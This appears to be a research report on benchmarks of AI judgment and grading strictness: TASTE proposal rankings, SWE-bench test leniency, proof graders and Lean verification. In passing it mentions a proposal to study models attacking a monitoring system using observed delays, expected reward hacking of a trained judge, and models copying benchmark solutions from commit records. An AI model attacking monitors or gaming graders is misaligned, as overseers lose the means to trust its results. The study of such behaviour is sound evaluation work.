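The team started with 93 proposals that people had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. Opus then wrote 80 new proposals for each of 45 questions, and several rounds of selection, mostly by AI models, reduced each set to three. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a monitoring system's designers never thought to test. A proposal for answering it was to measure whether a model attacks such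 a system more successfully after seeing side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the 135 proposals on a scale of 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored the proposals for each question and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

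To see whether a preference reflected more than one person's opinion, the team compared it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion. For proposals that answered the same question, they agreed this often:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
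| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, but it seems to have made confidence more informative, so that researchers who still felt sure afterwards were more likely to hold a view that others shared. The samples are small, with the 68% based on only 65 comparisons, but averaging two partners' original scores did not produce the same gain.

The benchmark therefore uses only strong-confidence scores from after the discussion. It also requires the researcher's scores for the two proposals to differ by at least 2 points. This requirement raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same question and from 64% to 79% for proposals on different questions. These filters left 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

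Human researchers agree with the labels on these 92 pairs an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41%.

### Where the 77% comes from

Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, because the proposals answered different questions and different people had rated them. Baig and colleagues therefore simulated a comparison. For each proposal, they randomly drew one of the scores from the two researchers who had rated it but had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. They then counted how often the higher-scoring proposal was also the one labeled as better, leaving out ties. This covered 85 of the 92 pairs.

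Using a different scorer for each proposal adds noise. Suppose a strict researcher gives the better proposal a 2 and a lenient one gives the worse proposal a 3. The worse proposal then ranks higher, even if either researcher would have chosen correctly after reading both. A more common method counts only the pairs for which one other researcher scored both proposals. It gives 83% agreement, but covers just 50 pairs. Some of the six-point difference from 77% may come from removing the noise, and some from those 50 pairs being easier. Baig and colleagues think 77% slightly underestimates human agreement.

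The estimate of human agreement could also be too high. They chose the filters partly because those filters raised agreement in the same data, which tends to exaggerate the effect. When they chose at random which pairs to drop to meet the cap on repeated proposals, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%. Leaving out all pairs that included any of the four most common proposals reduced human agreement to about 70%. Fable scored 62% on the remaining 52 pairs, so the gap was about 8 points instead of 17.

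The labels also come mostly from two researchers, who supplied 38 and 27 of the 92, so the main test told each model whose preference to predict. When the team instead asked the models for their own preferences, Fable stayed at 60%, but Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%.

With so few pairs, most of the models' scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. If 19 models had all guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. Fable's result is probably not pure luck, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. But the benchmark provides little evidence about which model has the best judgment.

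The models were weak at comparing proposals that answered the same question, and the reason is fairly clear. On these pairs, they often judged by how closely each proposal answered the question, although the instructions said to ignore this because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. Fable got 69% right on the 74 pairs with different questions and only 31% on the 18 pairs with a shared one. When the experimenters hid the shared question, five models' scores on these 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 points.

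One objection is that neither the people nor the models had enough time. Researchers spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals and another 60 discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal. That is enough to read a page and form an impression, but not to search for earlier work or think through how an experiment might fail. The models couldn't search the web, and most wrote little before answering. Only Fable clearly improved with more reasoning in both formats. Extra time alone may therefore not help the other models, though searching for related work might.

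The comparison also favours people in one respect, because the 77% was measured after they had discussed the proposals with a colleague, which the models didn't do. Before the discussion, even confident scores at least 2 points apart matched the other pair's preferences only 59% of the time for proposals on different questions, and 46% for proposals on the same question. A fair comparison would give the models a similar chance to revise their judgements.

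In the tests by Baig and colleagues, newer models were not consistently better than older ones. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%. Research judgment may improve more slowly than other abilities, but a small benchmark based on a few people's preferences would also give erratic results, even for a model with good judgment. A score below 50% can be bad luck, or it can mean that a model consistently rewards something the researchers disregard, as with the shared questions.

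### Rating arguments and leaving the conclusion open

Experts may find it easier to agree about an argument than about a whole project. Two philosophers who disagree about whether eating meat is wrong can still agree that a particular objection misreads the position it attacks. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a dataset called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). It contains 560 short texts that defend a position in philosophy, decision theory or AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated the arguments, and the task for AI models is to match those ratings.

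According to Epoch AI, the experts rated each argument on seven dimensions, including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it counts against that target and whether it is correct. A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Like pairwise accuracy, this score doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient. A model that rated every argument 20 points too high would get the same score as one that matched the experts exactly.

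To find out how consistent the ratings are, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. That is much more discussion than the TASTE researchers had, but it covers only a small part of the dataset. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that a perfect judge would score about 85, because the human ratings contain noise. The 1,461 arguments have 2,140 ratings in total, and fewer than half have a second rating. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so LMCA, like TASTE, mostly measures agreement with very few people.

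The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA with two tests that don't use expert ratings:

| Test | Weight | What counts as a good answer | Estimated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Ratings that match the experts' | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Probabilities and preferences that are consistent with each other | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | The correct choice on decision theory questions with an answer key | 100 |

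ACCoRD might check that the probability a model gives for *A* and *B* together is no higher than the probability it gives separately for *A*. As with other consistency tests, passing is weak evidence of good judgment, since a model that always answered 50% would pass this example. DTBench is nearly too easy, since Fable 5 already answers 98% of its questions correctly.

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6, compared with an estimated maximum of 91, but it scored 51% on TASTE. This difference is a reason not to treat either score as a measure of expert judgment in general. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model judges arguments well and projects badly, because its TASTE score has a margin of error of about 10 points and depends heavily on the wording of the instructions.

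*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to teach Qwen 3.6-27B to give LMCA ratings. The experimenters trained it on part of the data and tested it on the rest. The training closed about half the gap between Qwen and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, measured by how often and how badly each put arguments in the wrong order.

Much of the gain came from recognising very weak arguments. On one test set, the untrained model scored 29% of the worst model-written arguments and 10% of the worst human-written ones at least 0.9 out of 1. After training, it scored none of them that high. The 29% may have been high because other AI judges had selected the model-written arguments for the dataset, which favours arguments that fool AI judges. The improvement persisted when the experimenters reworded the arguments, so the trained model was not just relying on familiar phrases, but it could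 still be relying on some superficial feature that survives rewording.

The experimenters hope to use such a judge to train other models to argue better, but they expect reward hacking to be a serious problem. As in the debate experiments with maths solvers, a judge that does well on a fixed set of arguments may misjudge those from a solver trained to get high scores from it.

### What agreement leaves out

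TASTE and LMCA both depend on the assumption that agreement among experts indicates a good answer. Keeping only the cases where experts are likely to agree raises *reliability*, the likelihood that another expert would give the same label. But it can lower *validity*, which is how well the test measures what its designers care about, here the ability to choose good research.

A benchmark built only from cases where experts agree can give the same score to two AI judges when one is better than the other. Suppose experts agree on which proposal is better in 30 of 100 pairs and split evenly on the other 70. Two AI judges each match the experts on 27 of the 30, so they get the same score on a benchmark built from those pairs. On the other 70, one judge picks the project that would have worked out better 60% of the time, and the other 40% of the time. If the experts are right where they agree,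 the first judge makes 69 good choices out of 100 and the second makes 55.

TASTE's filters are looser than this, because they use one researcher's confidence as a stand-in for agreement. Of the 92 pairs, most of the other raters supported the label on 63 and opposed it on 16, and the rest were tied or unclear. Even so, the filters are designed to favour clear cases, and the 92 pairs are about 1% of the 9,045 possible pairs of the 135 proposals.

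Whether filtering out expert disagreements matters depends on why the experts disagree. In a sample of 129 disagreements from the TASTE discussions, about a third arose because someone had misread a proposal, found its wording confusing or didn't know about earlier work. Removing those labels improves the benchmark. But in 23% of cases the researchers expected different experimental results, and in another 21% they weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently. Good judgment would be most useful on these disagreements, and a benchmark that filters them out can't reward it.

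Keeping every comparison doesn't solve the problem either. Baig and colleagues also had researchers compare proposals written by people with proposals from their AI system, without a discussion stage or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time, but the researchers agreed with each other only about half the time, so they would probably have produced a similar result even if one side's proposals had been clearly better.

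Some evaluators avoid the problem by waiting for results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate, fixed model wrote the code. The score depends on how well the methods work and how much computing time they need, so no expert has to judge the design. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is consistent with the poor results on TASTE, because Sherburn supplied the research problems and the models only had to investigate them. It is harder to test this way whether a model can choose which of two problems deserves months of work, since somebody would have to carry out both projects and then decide which result mattered more.

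*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared proposals that models wrote using literature available in 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models came close on broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. Publications are easy to collect and don't require a panel of judges, but they record only what researchers chose to work on, so a model would lose points for proposing an excellent idea that nobody had pursued.

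## The same answers graded leniently and strictly

If a lax check makes weak and strong solvers look alike, a stricter check of the same answers should widen the gap between their scores. Researchers have tested this most directly by regrading fixed sets of AI-written code with better tests or human reviewers. Scores fell every time, but the gaps between solvers did not reliably widen.

### How a wrong program passes its tests

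SWE-bench is a benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests ("issues") in real Python projects. The solver is a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands. It writes a *patch*, a change to the project's code. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote alongside their own fix. A patch passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do.

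The developers wrote these tests to confirm one fix, so they had little reason to anticipate other people's mistakes. One issue was a request for a curve-fitting function in the plotting library Seaborn to handle missing data. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *UTBoost* that the original test used only data with values missing from both inputs. One agent's patch passed this test but stopped with an error when values were missing from only one input.

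The grading software can also misread the results. SWE-bench's program for reading test logs sometimes read a comment as the name of a test. After correcting the program, Yu and colleagues found 143 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as passing.

Researchers found similar problems earlier in simpler benchmarks. In 2023, Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which gave the short Python problems in HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. It creates new inputs by altering existing ones, such as by removing or repeating an item in a list. Using the resulting tests, called HumanEval+, Iyengar found that the original tests were more lenient with strong models than with weaker ones, so stricter grading can also narrow the gaps between models' scores.

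### More tests for SWE-bench

EvalPlus's method doesn't work for SWE-bench, where a test may depend on many files. UTBoost instead has a language model read the project and write more tests. If an agent's patch and the developers' patch behave differently on the extra tests, two researchers decide whether the original tests were too weak.

They found weak tests for 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that software developers had already screened. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of the 599 patches that had passed the original tests in Lite (28%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (16%). These rejections and the corrected log reader together changed the rank of 18 of 44 agents on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified.

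The stricter grading hardly changed the gap between the first-place and tenth-place agents. It went from 12.7 points to 13.0 on Lite, and from 6.4 to 6.2 on Verified. The top two agents on Verified had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, and both scored 53.6% under the stricter grading.

A much stricter regrading followed in March 2026, in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). A language model first wrote tests for the code that each fix affects. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that looked plausible and passed the existing tests, along with new tests to catch them. The resulting tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified.

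All 30 agents changed rank, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82. The table shows the original top five. Its last column is calculated as if the new tests were always right.

| Agent | Original score | New score | New rank | Share of its wrong patches that the original tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 78.8% | 62.2% | 5 | 44% |
| live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 65.4% | 1 | 35% |
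| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 8 | 40% |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 63.8% | 3 | 36% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 6 | 38% |

The range of scores among these five agents grew from 2.4 points to 4.2, but this is weak evidence that stricter tests separate agents better. Agents chosen for nearly equal scores will usually spread out when anything about the grading changes. Also, with 500 tasks, the margin of error on the gap between two agents is about 6 points if we treat their results as independent.

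Over all 30 agents, the original tests accepted about 36% of wrong patches. If that share had been the same for every agent, the stricter tests would have widened every gap between agents' scores by more than half. But the top five's average lead over all 30 grew only from 3.6 points to 3.8, because the original tests had accepted a somewhat larger share of the leaders' wrong patches, especially TRAE's. This is partly a selection effect, since an agent is more likely to top a leaderboard based on lax tests if those tests happen to miss its mistakes.

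The new tests can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' patch, and corrected them. Leaving out the 53 tasks entirely reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683 and raises the rank correlation to 0.86.

How much a patch should have to do is also debatable. One task was to change how the web framework Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The new test uses a password that isn't text, such as a whole number, and rejects 25 patches that don't convert it to text. The developers' patch converts it, but the paper's summary of the request doesn't mention such passwords. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, so the estimated number of wrong patches depends heavily on who writes the tests.

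Manual reviews of other agents' patches gave figures between these two. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), one audit of 251 patches from an early agent found that 12.75% were wrong but passed, and another study of three systems found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes 36% of the certainly wrong patches to faulty extra changes.

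Harder tasks don't necessarily come with stricter tests. SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on 150 tasks from the more difficult SWE-bench Pro, compared with 14.6 points on Verified. However, the Pro sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so it left out tasks where scores couldn't fall.

### Asking the people who maintain the code

Another way to regrade patches is to ask a project's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had adopted. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written a patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

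To allow for such rejections, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others only for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. The review therefore applied more criteria than the tests did, as well as checking more strictly whether the code worked.

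Newer models led older ones by less on adjusted acceptance than on test scores, because adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. The evidence for this is weak. The estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points, and it falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release. That restriction excludes GPT-5, whose code quality was noticeably worse than that of the Claude models. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the lead appeared to be larger on adjusted acceptance than on test scores.

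### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified was supposed to remove such tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61% of them because the tests might reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in Verified came from the tasks that remained.

Many of those 500 still had problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, partly because Verified's tasks had increasingly leaked into training data. Useful Machines reports that OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't consistently solve, and found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved,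 and faulty tasks may have caused many of those failures.

The recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, was no better. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that the audit covered 731 tasks and lists overly strict tests among the problems. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the developers' exact class names, which the issues didn't mention.

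These audits examined tasks and did not rescore the agents, so they don't show how rankings would change. If 30% of the tasks rejected every correct patch, no agent could score above 70% and all gaps between agents would shrink by 30%. But a model that has memorised the developers' patch can reproduce the required names and pass, so strict tests may favour the model that has memorised more over the one that programs better. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions directly from the projects' records of past changes.

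A test that could reject a correct patch causes a wrong verdict only if someone submits such a patch. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. The sample is small, so the true share could be almost 20%, but the result suggests that counting suspicious tests overstates how many verdicts are wrong.

### Writing checks automatically

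Adding tests that catch wrong programs tends to introduce tests that reject right ones, as happened with SWE-ABS. Veritas, published in November 2026, tries to control both errors when an AI agent writes the check. The agent sees the task but no solutions, and it receives three kinds of help:

- a list of the evidence that the finished check will be able to see, such as a database before and after the attempt;
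- a library of rules that apply in a field but that a task may not mention, such as an airline's baggage policy;
- nine principles for writing checks, including that each one should be as loose as possible while still telling right from wrong.

In one scientific task, an ordinary coding agent wrote a check that tested only whether the submitted program ran in the expected way, so it accepted a placeholder that always reported damage at the centre of a plate. Veritas's check simulated damage at known positions and rejected the placeholder.

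Zhang and colleagues compared the generated checks with official ones on four benchmarks, after removing official verdicts they had found unreliable. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa and counted a missing verdict as a mistake. Using the same underlying model as seven other agent programs, Veritas scored between 0.47 and 0.79 and beat the best of them by 0.03 to 0.08 on each benchmark. With GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI's own agent program beat Veritas on all three benchmarks that had results.

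The principles mattered most in customer-service tasks, where removing them lowered kappa from 0.79 to 0.25. Without them, the agent used its extra information to write more requirements and rejected correct work more often.

Even with the principles, the checks were often too strict. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. If correct attempts by real agents were accepted no more often, Youden's J could be at most 0.45, so a leaderboard that used these checks would show less than half of each true gap between agents. Most of the test answers were reference solutions, empty attempts or damaged versions of the reference, and real attempts may be harder to judge. The researchers didn't use the checks to rank solvers.

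### A right answer with a wrong proof

In mathematics, lenient grading usually checks only the final answer. When this is used to judge the whole proof, the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong proofs that end with the right answer. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which advanced models often reached correct answers through shortcuts or invented premises.

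A stricter check can compare the final answer with the answer key and also examine the reasoning. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) used 382 competition problems with known answers. One model checked the final answer and then whether each step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. On 200 solutions, its results agreed with a stronger model's judgment of the full proof 93.5% of the time, after people had resolved the disagreements.

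That is encouraging, but accuracy alone doesn't show how many wrong proofs were marked correct. People also checked only the cases where the two models disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake that both models made.

Petrov and colleagues used the extra check because their main aim was to compare the style of proofs. They noticed that models often wrote elegant but wrong proofs of problems they couldn't solve. Including these would have raised the style ratings of weaker models, so the researchers compared two models' proofs only when both had passed.

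### Automatic graders and mathematicians

QEDBench compares AI graders with experts on harder material. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. Forty-eight people with doctoral training in mathematics or theoretical computer science graded the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Where possible, two experts graded each problem's proofs independently and a third settled any disagreement.

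Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs with two rubrics written for each problem. The expert rubric allowed steps that a specialist would find obvious, while the course rubric also penalised using advanced theorems without proving them. The human experts used only the expert rubric. Since the published sample rubrics describe the main steps of a valid proof, the AI judges had far more help than a judge who sees only a problem and an answer.

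They still accepted many wrong proofs. The table shows three judges with both a pass rate and a false acceptance rate available. The experts' pass rate lets us calculate J and the gap each judge should show between two solvers, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, if it treats both alike.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | J | Expected gap between the two solvers |
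|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – | – | 9.6 points (actual) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 91% | 38.0% | 0.53 | 5.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 88% | 39.6% | 0.48 | 4.6 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 98% | 74.8% | 0.23 | 2.2 points |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', but only because it rejects more correct proofs, which offsets some of the wrong proofs it accepts. GPT-5.2 Pro is slightly better at telling correct proofs from wrong ones. Some of the false acceptances are borderline, since whether a proof gets a 0.75 or a 0.9 depends on whether the grader considers a flaw a small error or an oversight. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores differed from the experts' by 0.13 on average.

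More detailed instructions made little difference. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' was 0.69 with the expert rubric and 0.67 with the course rubric. But the experts hadn't graded by the course rubric, so a judge that followed it perfectly might also have agreed with them less.

A different grading procedure may help more. The October 2026 study by Ospanov and colleagues, which planted errors in olympiad proofs, also proposes a method called MABGrader. A model first writes a justification for every possible grade from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly rates how fair these justifications are, focusing on grades that look promising or that it has rarely examined. MABGrader's quadratic weighted kappa was 26.4% higher than that of the grader developed by Ma and colleagues, and its grading error was 14% lower. The 26.4% is a relative gain, so a kappa of 0.50 would rise to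 0.63. For comparison, the two experts' kappa was 0.76, and they gave the same grade 58% of the time.

A grade also doesn't show whether the grader found the real error, which Hard2Verify's labels for individual steps make it possible to check.

### Do the graders keep the experts' ranking?

Like the text-matching rule for trivia answers, a grader that misjudges many proofs may still rank solvers correctly. QEDBench offers some support for this. The automatic grades averaged 0.957 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 0.883 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the experts also ranked Gemini first, with an average score of 0.91. After accounting for proof quality and each judge's general strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no tendency for judges to favour solvers from their own model family.

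But graders can easily preserve the order of two clearly different solvers. For closer solvers, the gaps in the table would be hard to detect. With 272 proofs per solver, treated as independent samples, GPT-5.2 Pro's expected gap of 5.1 points has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, and Llama's gap of 2.2 points has a margin of about 4. The experts' gap of 9.6 points is larger than its margin of about 6.5.

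The judges' errors also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama scored proofs 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 too low, perhaps because they penalised proofs for omitting routine steps that the experts didn't require. Lenient grading in combinatorics helps the weakest solvers. By the experts' grading, Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 73% of the combinatorics problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%, so a lenient judge would hide much of the difference.

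Qwen and Llama also gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

The stricter course rubric did not separate the solvers better. It lowered Gemini's average automatic score to 0.926 and Claude's to 0.866, narrowing the gap from 0.074 to 0.060. One would expect this if the rubric mostly took points off good proofs for using advanced theorems and caught few additional errors.

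The olympiad study can't show whether automatic graders preserve the ranking of solvers, because its 48 proofs are altered reference solutions rather than the work of competing solvers. Testing this would require expert-graded proofs from several solvers of similar ability, with enough proofs from each to establish their true order.

### What the author of a problem can see

The person who posed a problem may notice errors that another expert would miss. First Proof, a benchmark by Abouzaid and colleagues, consists of ten questions from mathematicians' own research whose answers had never been public. The mathematician who posed each question also assessed the AI answers to it. The models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, failed on nearly all the questions. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts the mathematicians' comments into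 types of error.

Martin Hairer's question concerned the Φ<sup>4</sup><sub>3</sub> measure, a probability distribution from quantum field theory. The question was whether shifting the random field by a fixed function gives an equivalent distribution, meaning one that assigns probability zero to the same events. It does not. A model concluded that it does, after assuming that the Φ<sup>4</sup><sub>3</sub> measure is equivalent to a simpler distribution, the Gaussian free field. This assumption is false in three dimensions, but the model called it a fundamental result and reasoned correctly from it. A grader who accepted the assumption as background knowledge would find nothing wrong with the deductions that follow. Hairer could see that the question depended on it.

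Some answers to Lauren Williams's question replaced the special polynomials she had specified with a better-known kind and solved the resulting problem instead. Another used a standard construction that the question excluded because it made the task trivial. Such answers can be mathematically sound, so the grader has to know which conditions make the problem hard.

Abouzaid's own question was about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. The model showed that one can smooth it near each corner, but never checked that these local solutions fit together. No step was wrong, and Abouzaid remarked that a proof like this looks complete. A judge who checks each step separately could easily pass it.

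An answer key would have caught the error in the answer to Hairer's question, since the final answer was wrong. It would not have helped with Daniel Spielman's question, where the model stated a correct bound but gave only a vague sketch of a proof that Spielman thought unlikely to work.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also tested whether software could find unsupported premises. They collected eight proofs, covering three of the questions, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those in First Proof. They read the proofs themselves and found a crucial unjustified claim in each. Their program searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asked a language model whether the claim needed support. It found a problem in four of the proofs. The other four contained no such phrase, but used real theorems or formulas in settings where they don't apply.

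All five claims the program flagged were real problems, but every proof in the test was wrong, so this is little evidence of how often it would object to a correct proof. First Proof also did not have other specialists grade the same answers without seeing the authors' comments. That comparison would show how many of these errors an ordinary expert referee would have caught.

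## Checking machine-made mathematics in practice

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics papers. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group covers one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. Referees could not keep up with the model, which the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says took about three hours per result on average in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

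The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45% of the papers came with code for the proof assistant Lean. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

### How a small program checks a huge proof

A proof on paper leaves out steps that its author expects readers to fill in. Lean's small core program, the *kernel*, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. A proof that applies a lemma, for instance, must show that the lemma's conditions hold. The olympiad proof described at the beginning skipped this, so the kernel would reject it.

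The kernel's check doesn't depend on where the proof came from or why it works. A formal proof is therefore a certificate in the complexity-theory sense, and someone who can't follow the argument can still know that the theorem is true.

Until recently, writing such proofs was extremely slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. The proof had 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check it. The check succeeded on a machine that Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

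### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In his view, he knows a result is true only once he has studied it and convinced himself. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further in *The Industrialization of Noise*, arguing that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising it, and that hundreds of unreadable proofs use up the attention this requires.

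Other people can repeat the check, and they don't have to use the same software. Lean's developers (2026) list kernels written independently in several programming languages, and point out that a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug. Buzzard mentions that Lean has had a *soundness bug*, a flaw that could let a false theorem through. But a false theorem is much less likely to get past two independent kernels than one.

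The axioms can be inspected too. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that Lean and an extended version of standard set theory have the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The extension adds an axiom that provides infinitely many extremely large infinite sets.

Mathematicians take most of the theorems they use on trust, but sometimes an expert wants more certainty than reading a proof can provide. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to find out whether a difficult proof was correct. Volunteers finished a version of the proof in the proof assistant Lean in July 2022.

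Friedman's objection therefore gives little reason to doubt a checked theorem. It applies better to understanding, because a person can verify a certificate without learning anything about why the theorem is true.

### What the kernel leaves to people

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, divide verification into three layers:

| Layer | Question | Who or what checks it |
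|---|---|---|
| Derivational validity | Does every step follow? | The kernel |
| Representational fidelity | Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians intended? | An expert who knows the subject and reads Lean |
| Epistemic significance | Is the result new, and does it matter? | The research community, over time |

Buzzard gives an example of a failure in the second layer. Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem as "*a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so this statement is false.

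People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If a slip required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true because no such *n* exists, and the kernel would accept a very short proof.

Careful people make subtler mistakes of this kind. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2017 observation about the work behind the Kepler proof, which bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius *r* by π/√18 + *c*/*r*. The bound allowed a different constant *c* for each packing, but the intended statement needed one *c* for all of them. The limiting density is unaffected, because *c*/*r* still vanishes for any single packing as *r* grows.

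### A short statement can still be hard to check

In August 2026, OpenAI released results on ten problems, all with Lean proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of the release a person would need to read to check its fidelity. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1.

However, the statements contained 218 definitions written for the release, instead of ones the Lean community had already vetted. For example, the file on the problem of finding the closest point in a lattice had its own definitions of a Turing machine and of NP. An expert would have to compare each of these with its standard meaning. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that the reading is short but requires people who are very hard to find. The release listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI did this job, though a person may also have read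 the statements.

The number of definitions probably overstates the difficulty, since some are routine, but definitions in other files can add to the work. Buzzard discusses the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones.

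Buzzard thinks the best evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition could easily leave a group off the list and make the theorem false. But the proof wouldn't rule out a definition that was too broad, if the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list.

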